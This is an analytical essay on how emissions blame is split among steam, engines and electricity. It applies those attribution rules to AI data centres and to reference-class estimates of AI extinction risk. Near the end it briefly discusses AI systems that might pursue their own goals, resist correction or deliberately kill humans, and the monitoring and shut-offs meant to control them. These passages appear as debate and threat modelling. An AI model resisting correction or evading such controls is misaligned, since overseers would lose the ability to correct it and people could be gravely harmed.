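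Electrification's share changes sign when x passes 1. A negative share means that electrification reduced emissions, because people would have burned more coal in steam engines than the power station did. The shares of coal and steam then add up to 1.07 tonnes, and electrification's share is −0.07 tonnes. Lando and Schweizer give a medical example of a negative contribution. A doctor prescribes the wrong drug, which would have killed the patient, but the patient survives because a nurse carelessly forgets to give it.

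In American factories, electrification's share was probably positive at first and negative later. On the assumptions used earlier, a unit of work in about 1902 took 3.3 kilograms of coal with a factory's own steam engine and 3.9 kilograms with electricity from a coal-fired station, so x was about 0.85 and electrification's share was +0.05 tonnes for each tonne from the station. By 1920 electric drive needed 1.8 kilograms. If steam engines had not improved by then, x would be 1.83 and the share −0.28 tonnes.

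But this assumes that factories would have done just as much work without electricity. If they would have done less than 55% of the work they did in 1920, x falls below 1 and the share is positive again. For an aluminium smelter x is close to zero, because a steam engine could not have done the job, so electrification's share is about a third. The sign of the share therefore depends on how much demand electricity created and how much it took over from steam.

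#### Why people use it

The Shapley value is the only rule that always meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, contributors that always add the same amount get equal shares, and a contributor that never adds anything gets nothing. Fourth, calculating the shares for two power stations separately and adding them gives the same result as calculating them for both stations together.

Lando and Schweizer cite conditions of this kind as one reason to prefer the Shapley value to the NESS test. In their example of the two polluters, the firm that emits 15 units would cause damage of 225 by itself and would add 975 if the other were already polluting. Its share is the average of these, 600. The share of the firm that emits 25 units is 1,000. The shares add up to the actual damage of 1,600 and, in this case, are proportional to the firms' emissions.

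The shares depend heavily on which contributors are listed. If all are necessary, listing steam's boiler and turbine separately gives four contributors a quarter of a tonne each and raises steam's total from a third of a tonne to a half. Adding the customer and the growing economy to coal, steam and electrification would give each a fifth. The formula doesn't determine which list is right. It gives equal shares because every contributor is necessary, without measuring how much each one did, so Lewontin's objection still applies.

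### Charging every cause with the whole tonne

Full counting assigns the whole tonne to every necessary cause instead of dividing it. If coal, steam and electrification were all needed, each is assigned one tonne, for a total of three. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several people's wrongful acts were all necessary for a harm, the law commonly holds each of them liable for all of it. The victim can claim the full loss from any of them but can't collect it more than once.

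Double counting is an error when someone adds the charges to find out how much CO2 people emitted. Company accounts make this mistake easy. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard, a utility reports a tonne from its chimney as a direct emission. An aluminium company that buys the electricity reports the same tonne as an indirect emission, and the mine that sold the coal may report it too. Adding the three companies' totals would then count the tonne three times.

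Adding up savings can cause the same error. Suppose a coal-fired station emits 10 million tonnes a year. Closing it would save 10 million tonnes, and so would persuading all its customers to stop using its electricity. Doing both would still save only 10 million, so a government that counted 20 million towards its target would overstate its progress by 10 million tonnes.

Double counting is harmless when each cause is considered separately. A smoker who worked with asbestos may have a cancer that avoiding either exposure would have prevented. If a study of such workers finds that smoking was necessary for 80% of their cancers and asbestos for 60%, the shares add up to 140% because at least 40% of the cancers needed both. Coal-fired electricity likewise needed both steam turbines and customers for electricity, so its emissions can be attributed in full to each, as long as nobody mistakes the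 sum for actual emissions.

Full counting overstates the difference a cause made if something else would have replaced it. If coal and steam would have emitted 0.6 tonnes without the grid, full counting still attributes the whole tonne to the grid, while a but-for count attributes 0.4 tonnes.

### Three technologies under four rules

The table shows how many billion tonnes of fossil CO2 would be attributed to each technology under four rules, out of roughly 1,850 billion tonnes emitted since 1850. It leaves out furnaces, stoves and other uses that involve no engine or power station.

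| Technology | Machine that burns the fuel | Last energy carrier | But-for test | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | 545 (29%) | 75 (4%) | 300 to 545 | 195 to 290 |
| Internal combustion | 450 (24%) | 370 (20%) | 40 to 450 | 210 to 230 |
| Electrification | 0 | 550 (30%) | −110 to 550 | −35 to 185 |

If emissions are assigned to the machine that burns the fuel, steam gets 75 billion tonnes from piston engines and about 470 billion from boilers in steam-turbine power stations. Internal combustion gets 370 billion from vehicles and other engines, plus about 80 billion from gas turbines and diesel engines in power stations. Electrification gets nothing, because electrical generators and power lines burn no fuel. Assigning emissions to the last energy carrier instead moves all 550 billion tonnes from power stations to electrification.

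The upper figures in the but-for column assume that people would have used nothing in place of the technology. The lower ones assume a dirty substitute:

- For steam, gas turbines generate the same electricity with about half the CO2. Waterwheels replace the piston engines and emit nothing, so steam still answers for all 75 billion tonnes from those.
- For internal combustion, electric cars charged from coal-fired stations save a quarter of the emissions from petrol cars. Machines that emit just as much replace everything else.
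- For electrification, people burn 1.2 tonnes of CO2's worth of fuel in their own engines for every tonne that power stations released. If the figure were 0.6 tonnes, electrification would answer for 220 billion.

The Shapley column splits emissions outside power stations equally between the engine and its fuel. It splits emissions from power stations among the fuel, the engine or turbine, and electrification. If all three are needed, steam gets 195 billion tonnes, internal combustion 210 billion, electrification 185 billion and the fuels 405 billion. The other end of each range comes from applying the 1.2-tonne case to every power station.

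The zero for electrification is the most certain entry because it follows from the rule. The other entries in the columns for machines and carriers are rough because they rely on estimates of how much fuel engines and power stations burned before modern records. Better records could improve these entries, which don't require guessing what people would have done otherwise.

Every entry in the but-for and Shapley columns depends on such a guess, including the ones that assume no substitute. The entries for electrification are the weakest, because even their sign is uncertain. The upper figures in the but-for column add up to 1,545 billion tonnes, although the machines and power stations in the table released only 995 billion.

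The Shapley range for internal combustion is narrow mainly because the calculation varies what would have replaced the grid but not what would have replaced the petrol engine, so the range understates the uncertainty. Including industrial growth as another necessary contributor would lower the figures for all three technologies to about 140 billion tonnes each.

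## Steam, combustion and electricity in the argument about AI

Depending on the attribution rule, electrification is responsible for 550 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions, for none, or for a small net reduction. People who compare AI with electricity rarely say which rule they have in mind. The choice matters to anyone who treats the safety record of earlier technologies as evidence about AI.

### What people infer from electricity

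Narayanan and Kapoor set out their comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They count both electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this history mainly to infer how quickly AI will change the economy. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, reorganise the work and train people differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, which would leave time to adapt.

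They also use history to argue that regulation can stop companies from competing by neglecting safety. Their examples include nineteenth-century steamboats, mines and early aviation, where companies left others to suffer the consequences of accidents until regulators stepped in. They see little reason for countries to compete this way over AI, because if a country neglected safety, most of the accidents would happen there.

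Climate change doesn't fit that pattern. A steamboat boiler that bursts kills people nearby, but the CO2 from the boiler's fire spreads around the world. Each country bears only a small part of the harm from its own coal, which is one reason governments have been slow to act. The essay lists harsh working conditions and inequality among the harms of the Industrial Revolution, but mentions the climate only as an example of how much power people now have.

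Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any reference class exists for the risk of extinction from AI. They do not argue that the risk is low on the grounds that electricity didn't cause extinction. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they reject animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. They argue that none of these provides evidence about whether people could build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

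Forecasts of extinction from AI vary far more than an insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk, which might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer uses. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialist forecasters put it close to zero.

The history of electricity is a reasonable guide to how fast AI will spread, but not to whether it will kill everyone. Factories had to reorganise around electric motors and may have to do so again around AI, but motors never put people at risk of losing control of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore support the simple reassuring argument less than their title suggests.

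### An estimate from past inventions

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) estimates the risk of extinction from superhuman AI using several reference classes, including past inventions that might have seemed threatening. For that class, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff picked out inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions that one could imagine leading to something like extinction, and found that none had caused it.

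No extinctions among n inventions might suggest that the risk is zero, but a short run of good luck would look the same. Freitas-Groff therefore started from a prior, which is a spread of beliefs about the rate before looking at the record. The prior was a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary invention that was half a catastrophe and half safe. After k catastrophes among n technologies, the average estimate of the rate is

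(k + 0.5)/(n + 1)

With k = 0, this is 1/(2n + 2).

Freitas-Groff counted the inventions in three ways, each giving a different chance of extinction within 50 years of a new threatening invention. Counting each one separately gives 0.61%, which by the formula means about 81 inventions. Grouping them into distinct categories gives 5%, or nine categories. The third method applies the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly link to extinction to the past, and gives 6.33%, or about seven technologies.

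All three counts include the same number of extinctions, so the tenfold range comes entirely from how finely one divides the past. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and thinks these figures are probably too high, because the prior starts at 50% and leaves out other evidence, such as how long humans have survived. Across all the reference classes, the estimates of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

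Choosing inventions by whether they would have seemed threatening also leaves out harms that nobody foresaw. An observer in 1712 might have worried that Newcomen's engine would explode, but could hardly have worried about the climate.

### How the blame changes the base rate

The same formula shows how much attribution matters when the forecast is about catastrophes like climate change rather than extinction. The table uses Lipsey and colleagues' 24 general-purpose technologies, except in the last row. The calculations treat climate change, for now, as a catastrophe and the only one.

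| What the forecaster blames | Catastrophes (k) | Cases (n) | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels or economic growth | 0 | 24 | 2% |
| Steam alone | 1 | 24 | 6% |
| Steam and internal combustion, as the machines that burn the fuel | 2 | 24 | 10% |
| Steam, internal combustion and electricity | 3 | 24 | 14% |
| The industrial revolution, in a class with only the farming revolution | 1 | 2 | 50% |

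The rate can rise from 2% to 14% without any disagreement about CO2 emissions. If the forecaster also blames the four kinds of engine-driven vehicle on the list, the count rises to seven catastrophes and the rate to 30%, although all seven are the same case of global warming.

A Shapley split avoids this multiplication. If fuel, engine and electricity were all necessary wherever people used them, the three technologies are to blame for 590 of the 1,850 billion tonnes of fossil CO2, or about 0.32 of a catastrophe. Putting 0.32 into the formula gives 3.3%. (The formula assumes whole catastrophes, so this is only a rough guide.)

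The last row is for readers who expect AI to change the economy as deeply as farming and industry did. With only two cases, the prior strongly affects the rate, which would be 17% even if neither revolution were blamed. Farming may also be to blame, since clearing land releases CO2, and blaming both revolutions raises the rate to 83%.

The 2% in the first row also depends on everything else on the list being harmless. But the list includes the three-masted sailing ship, and such ships carried European diseases that killed a large part of the population of the Americas. One could blame the germs rather than the ships, much as one could blame coal rather than engines.

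### How bad a catastrophe has to be

None of these percentages is an estimate of extinction risk. Climate change has not caused human extinction, so k is zero for extinction whichever technology is blamed for the warming. The record could not have included an extinction anyway, because nobody would have survived to write it. With k at zero and 24 technologies, the formula always gives 2%, and this number comes from the prior. A forecaster who started from 1% instead of 50%, and held that belief just as loosely, would get 0.04%.

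Climate change can raise a base rate only if the forecaster defines catastrophe as something less than extinction. Freitas-Groff draws on sources with two very different thresholds. The lower comes from a classification of AI incidents, in which a "critical" incident kills or nearly kills many people, or seriously disrupts a country or the world. The higher comes from a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who count only the end of human life or a permanent collapse of civilisation. They put the chance of climate change causing either at 1 in 2 million a year, the same as for nuclear war.

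The 2022 forecasting tournament used a threshold in between.

| Threshold | Has warming reached it? |
|---|---|
| Many deaths, or serious disruption of a country or the world | Yes |
| At least 10% of humanity dead within five years | No |
| Extinction, or collapse without recovery | No |

Warming therefore counts as a catastrophe only at the lowest of these thresholds. Road crashes also meet that threshold, killing more than a million people a year, so the motor vehicle would qualify even if it emitted no greenhouse gases. The dispute about which technology caused climate change matters most to a forecaster who chooses a threshold that warming meets and road deaths don't, such as damage to the whole planet that lasts for centuries. Such damage is a sensible thing to worry about, but people usually mean something else by an AI catastrophe.

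Further warming could also reach a higher threshold later, so a record that is clean by the tournament's definition in 2026 might not be in 2100.

### The record in 1900, 1938, 1988 and 2026

A forecaster's answer also depends on the date. In 1832 Charles Babbage, a mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, noted that the fires of steam engines were adding large amounts of "carbonic acid" (CO2) to the air, and that nobody knew enough about how nature removed it. He did not predict that the gas would warm the planet. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the world by 5–6 °C, but he expected this to take many centuries and thought a warmer climate would be welcome.

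Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, collected temperature records from about 150 weather stations in the 1930s. In 1938 he reported that the world had warmed by about a quarter of a degree in 50 years and attributed more than half of this to CO2. Most meteorologists were unconvinced, and Callendar thought the warming would help farmers and delay the next ice age. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that he was 99% sure the warming was not a natural variation.

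The emissions in the table are approximate.

| Year | Fossil CO2 released since 1850, billion tonnes | State of the science | What a forecaster would have recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 45 | A calculation that few people thought urgent | No catastrophe |
| 1938 | 170 | A claimed warming that most experts doubted | No catastrophe |
| 1988 | 750 | Strong evidence, still in dispute | A probable future harm |
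| 2026 | 1,900 | Settled, with 1.36 °C of human-caused warming by 2024 | A present harm, with the blame in dispute |

About 16 of the 24 technologies existed in 1900, including steam, internal combustion and electricity. None of them was then to blame for a catastrophe, so the formula would have given 3%.

The forecaster of 1900 was right about the past, since the fossil CO2 released by then had warmed the world by only two or three hundredths of a degree. Most of the harm came later, when many more people used the same technologies. There were two delays, one before the harm became large and another before scientists could be sure of it.

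This is a good reason not to read much into the early record of any technology. Electricity and the petrol engine had both been in use for more than a century by 1988. ChatGPT, which brought AI to a mass public, came out in November 2022, so judging AI by its record since then is like judging electricity in 1886, four years after Pearl Street opened. A careful forecaster might leave out any technology less than a century old. That would remove five of the 24 technologies, including the computer and the internet, and raise the rate from 14% to 18% if three catastrophes are counted.

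The delay may be shorter with AI because it has spread quickly and far more people are looking for its harms than ever measured the air around steam engines. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, has entries going back to 1982. Narayanan and Kapoor value it but point out that it relies on news reports, so it omits incidents that journalists don't cover.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes unpredictable social effects as a hallmark of powerful technologies, from cars to social media, and says that these effects usually can't be worked out from the technology alone. Warming is a partial exception, because Arrhenius worked it out from physics, though he misjudged how much coal and oil people would burn.

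### Credit for growth, blame for coal

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay credits electrification with making factories more productive and doesn't discuss the CO2 that came with it. Many people go further, crediting electricity with growth and blaming coal for the emissions. They seem to use one rule for credit and another for blame. If electricity only carried energy from the coal to the factory, coal should get the credit for the growth as well as the blame. But if electricity deserves the credit because customers wanted it, it should also be blamed for the 550 billion tonnes of emissions.

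One defence of crediting electricity with the productivity and blaming coal for the CO2 is to apply the same test to both, which is to look at what changes when a factory switches its power supply. A factory that moves from coal power to hydropower keeps the benefit of its electric motors and loses the emissions. If it goes back to a steam engine and belts instead, it loses that benefit and still produces smoke.

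But the defence works only to the extent that there was enough clean electricity to meet demand. Without coal, many factories would have got motors decades later or not at all. So some of the growth depended on coal, and anyone who blames coal for all of the CO2 should also credit it with that part of the growth.

Likewise, critics of electricity who count every tonne of emissions from power stations should count every hospital refrigerator and factory those stations supplied.

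### Applying the rules to data centres

AI runs mostly in data centres, large buildings full of computers. The IEA puts their share of the world's electricity use at 1.5% in 2025 and expects about 3% by 2030. Their electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity use as a whole, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. At the world average for CO2 per kilowatt-hour, they caused about 200 million tonnes of CO2 emissions that year, or 0.5% of the fossil CO2 total. Only part of this is due to AI, since data centres also store photographs and process bank payments.

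Forecasts of data centre emissions have risen a little. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports that the IEA expected 300 million tonnes in 2035. A year later the agency had raised its forecast to about 350 million, or around 2% of all emissions from electricity, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. In the IEA's faster-growth case, data centres would produce 1.4% of the world's CO2 emissions by 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*.

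How much of the 200 million tonnes to attribute to data centres depends on the rule:

- Blaming the machine that burns the fuel attributes nothing to them, because computers have no chimneys.
- Blaming the last energy carrier also attributes nothing to them, because electricity gets the whole amount.
- Full counting attributes all 200 million tonnes to them, and the same tonnes again to power stations and coal.
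- A Shapley split among the fuel, the turbine, the grid and the data centre gives the data centre a quarter, or 50 million tonnes, if all four were necessary.

Anyone who blames coal rather than electricity for power station emissions would also have to accept that AI is not to blame for its data centres' emissions. Few critics of AI would accept that conclusion, and perhaps few supporters would want to defend it when faced with a new gas plant.

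The emissions attributed to AI could be much higher if they include those from the economic growth it causes. If AI added 0.3 percentage points a year to the world's economic growth for ten years, the economy would end up about 3% larger than it otherwise would. If emissions rose in proportion, they would be more than 1.1 billion tonnes a year higher, about three times the emissions the IEA expects from all data centres in 2035. As with computers, the emissions that AI helps to prevent might outweigh this increase.

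#### One company, two totals

Companies already have to choose between methods for reporting emissions from the electricity they buy. The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions of the grids it draws on. The market-based method also accounts for contracts, so a company that buys wind power can report lower emissions even if the nearest power station burns gas.

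Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 15.1 million tonnes of emissions from purchased electricity for 2025 by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based method. Both methods follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The company's announcement, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), said that operational emissions had fallen by 2%. On the same day, Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported that Google's greenhouse gas emissions had reached a record. Both can be right, because emissions can fall by one measure and rise by another. ESG Dive explains that Google uses the market-based figure for its climate goals.

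Critics think that buying clean energy elsewhere hides data centres' real emissions. A researcher at the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, made this argument to Computer Weekly when Google reported a 12% fall in its data-centre emissions for 2024.

The but-for test helps show what they disagree about. If nobody would have built a wind farm without Google's contract, the contract prevented emissions, and the market-based figure is closer to the difference Google made. If the wind farm would have been built anyway, the contract prevented no emissions and only lets Google cite the wind farm. Brandt says that Google signed agreements for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025, but how much of this would have been built without Google is a guess.

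### Harm without an accident or misuse

Electricity use is a small part of what people fear from AI. People often divide the larger dangers into accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting someone, and misuse, such as a fraudster faking a voice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division leaves out harms that occur when a technology works as intended and nobody abuses it. They call these risks structural because they come from how the technology changes people's incentives and choices.

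Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railway before the First World War. Timetables fitted together so tightly that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped to start the war, even though it involved no railway accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention climate change as a bad outcome that can happen without anyone wanting it.

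Climate change is a clear case of structural harm. A steam engine adds CO2 to the air even when it works properly and its owner uses it as the maker intended. A safety record that listed only accidents and misuse, such as burst boilers and sabotage, would have left out nearly all the warming.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that AI might help a country find its rival's missile submarines. The rival might then fear losing its weapons and be quicker to use them in a crisis. If a nuclear war followed, AI might have had no part in the fighting, and someone who blames only the last step would blame the missiles or the generals. Under the NESS test, AI would also be a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the war. Under the but-for test, it would be a cause only if the war would not have happened without it.

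A disagreement about biological weapons rests on a similar choice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the information is already online and the same defences work with or without AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is close to a but-for test, and it holds if attackers would have done equally well without AI. If AI helps people carry out attacks that would otherwise have failed, AI is to blame for those attacks by the same test.

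Blaming the last step is also a problem with general-purpose technologies, because they usually do harm through something else, such as coal, a germ or a malicious person. A forecaster who always blames that other thing will never attribute harm to the technology, so the lack of harms on its record is no evidence that it is safe.

### A slow harm, large benefits and machines that act

An optimist about AI can accept that steam, engines and electricity share the blame for climate change and still find their record encouraging. Warming took more than a century to become serious, which gave people time to notice and respond, as they are now doing. In 2025, solar power was for the first time the largest contributor to growth in the world's energy supply, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, the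 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an example of countries cooperating to limit a technology's unintended effects.

The timing of emissions weakens this reply. About 60% of all fossil CO2 was emitted after Hansen's testimony in 1988, and total emissions are still rising. People had time to act and mostly didn't use it. A slow harm is easier to correct than a fast one, and climate change is evidence that people can respond late, but it is weaker evidence that they respond well.

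Optimists can also argue that the benefits were larger than the harm. Most people would probably rather live with engines, electricity and 1.36 °C of warming than without any of them. But a forecaster counting catastrophes has to include climate change even if the machines were worth building. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to enjoy its benefits.

Critics of the comparison object that AI may act on its own. Resistance to closing coal mines came from their owners, whereas an AI system that pursued its own goals might itself resist correction. Optimists who hope to fix problems as they appear are relying on being able to correct such systems. Freitas-Groff similarly argues that killing every human would be hard to do by accident but easier for something that was trying. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* adds that people could turn to brain work when machines replaced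 muscle power, and asks what they will turn to if machines replace brain work too.

On this view, the closest precedents for AI lie outside technology, such as the arrival of a more intelligent species, which is another of Freitas-Groff's reference classes. Humans seem to have wiped out 62–80% of the large animal species in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, and 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Most other comparisons between species give far lower numbers, and the average for the class is under 7%. Animals also had no say in designing humans, whereas people design AI.

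Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI is a tool that people can control with ordinary methods such as monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs. Whether they are right depends on how AI systems behave, which facts about steam engines can't establish. Both sides could therefore agree that energy technologies are a poor reference class for estimating extinction risk, although one side thinks no class is good enough and the other thinks there are better ones.

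### Choosing the rule in advance

Forecasters call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis". One side cites electricity to argue that the risk from AI is low, the other cites extinct mammoths to argue that it is high, and the exchange can go on indefinitely. Freitas-Groff considers this a real problem but still finds the exercise useful, because some classes are more plausible than others and it at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low number.

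People in the argument can also counter a claim by switching attribution rules. Someone who is told that electricity caused climate change can answer that coal did, and someone who is told that coal isn't a technology can answer that mining is. An obvious remedy is to make everyone choose a rule before looking at the results.

That would prevent some inconsistent arguments. A person who had committed to blaming fuels rather than machines couldn't later blame AI for its data centres' emissions, and one who had committed to full counting couldn't excuse electricity. But everyone already knows how each rule treats climate change, so people could still choose the one that gives the answer they want. They would also have to agree on the list of technologies, the threshold for a catastrophe and when a technology is old enough to judge. An attribution rule doesn't set the threshold, and with three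 technologies to blame, changing it from serious disruption to extinction lowers the rate from 14% to 2%.

Google's emissions are a fair example of what to expect. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol set both methods for calculating them before Google reported its figures. This narrowed the argument, because nobody needs to dispute how to calculate either total, but people still argue about which total to believe.

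Choosing a rule in advance would work better for harms that have not happened yet. Forecasters could decide now whether to blame AI if a criminal uses it to shut down a power grid, if two countries' AI systems push them into a war that neither wanted, or if economic growth caused by AI raises emissions. They could not pick a rule to suit the result, because nobody knows how often such things will happen.
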